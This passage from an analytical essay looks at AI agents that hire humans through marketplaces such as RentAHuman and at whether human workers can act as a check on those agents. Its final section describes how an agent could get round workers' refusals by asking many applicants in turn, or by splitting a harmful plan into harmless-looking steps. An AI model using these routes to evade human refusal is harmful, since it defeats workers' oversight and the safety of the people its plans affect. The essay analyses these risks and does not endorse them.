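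Far fewer jobs exist. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) found 303 public listings on 20 February, with 50,953 applications in total. Of the 37 listings marked as completed, 35 had filled no places. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), the reporter earned nothing.

It is also unclear how many of the employers are AI agents. Software channels accounted for 99 of the 303 listings, but people can use those channels too. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined a larger set from 31 May, almost all from RentAHuman. Of the 779 listings that remained after removing advertisements and others that offered no task, the sites labelled the requester as human in 676 and as an agent or bot in 72. Those 72 came from 20 displayed names. The labels are unreliable, since in February every listing posted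 through software was labelled "human". But even if the true share of agents is several times higher, they posted few listings given the publicity.

Fewer than half of the 779 tasks involved doing anything in the physical world, although that was RentAHuman's intended purpose. More than half of the listings YeckehZaare collected had been cancelled, and two rival sites were almost empty. In October, *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) still described the site's success as symbolic. RentAHuman shows that software can book a person for an errand, but so far there is little evidence of much demand for this.

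### Does needing hands make it less of an agent?

Project Vend is evidence that relying on people for physical work does not make an AI shopkeeper less of an agent. Claudius depended on people to fill the fridge in both phases, yet it got much better at running the shop. Its worst failures, such as stocking unprofitable cubes, were in pricing and judgement, and robot arms would not have prevented them.

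An agent can also choose to hire someone for the results it expects. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs told Euronews (2026) that Mona worked out that someone needed to make the coffee, so it advertised for baristas. A restaurant owner who can't cook does the same, and nobody thinks that makes the owner less of an agent. Companies are a closer comparison because they have no bodies and act only through people.

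The better argument for the first claim is that workers often supply judgment as well as labor. The baristas knew what happens to an egg in a high-speed oven, and the café would have had a worse day if they had done exactly as Mona suggested. An observer might therefore credit Mona with some good sense that belonged to the staff. Replacing the staff with people who follow every instruction to the letter would show how much of it was theirs.

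A second claim, that needing hands only makes a system less autonomous, overlooks the effect on its agency. The shop is less autonomous because it can't operate without people, but its agency depends on whether the work gets done. Suppose a shopkeeping agent has one worker, who accepts 60 per cent of its requests, so 60 jobs in 100 get done. If it can ask three such workers in turn, and they decide independently, about 94 get done. Each job still needs a person, so the agent is no more autonomous than before, but it has more agency. Using a robot that needed nobody but dropped half the bottles would make the agent more autonomous and reduce its agency.

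Unlike an ordinary employer, Luna can't owe wages or appear in court, so Andon Labs has to take legal responsibility for every job Luna offers. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) cites a warning by the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen that a company could one day lose all its people without anybody noticing, because its products and paperwork would look the same. However, someone trying to recover unpaid wages from such a company would notice quickly.

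### What a refusal changes

A worker who serves as a component of an AI agent's plan can also act as an overseer by refusing a job because of its purpose, which could stop the agent from doing harm. Turning down a job because of a dentist's appointment only delays the agent. To refuse over a job's purpose, the worker has to know what it is, and someone paid $25 to photograph a shop's back door sees only one step of the plan. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, warns that marketplaces of this kind will have to detect harmful combinations of harmless-looking steps.

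Refusing an agent can also cost a worker pay. Luna's staff can argue with Luna without risking their income because Andon Labs guarantees their pay and gives them legal protection. But on RentAHuman, workers get paid only once the agent accepts their proof, according to heise online's *Rent a human*.

Above all, a refusal matters less when the agent can ask someone else. Suppose nine people in ten would turn down a certain job on principle. An agent would have a 10 per cent chance of getting it done if it asked one person, and an 88 per cent chance if it asked 20. In February, the average RentAHuman listing had 168 applicants. Claudius had only Andon Labs to ask, so a refusal there would have left the fridge empty. Workers on a large marketplace could regain some of the power to block a job by agreeing in advance which jobs they will all turn down, because asking 20 of them would then be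 no better than asking one.
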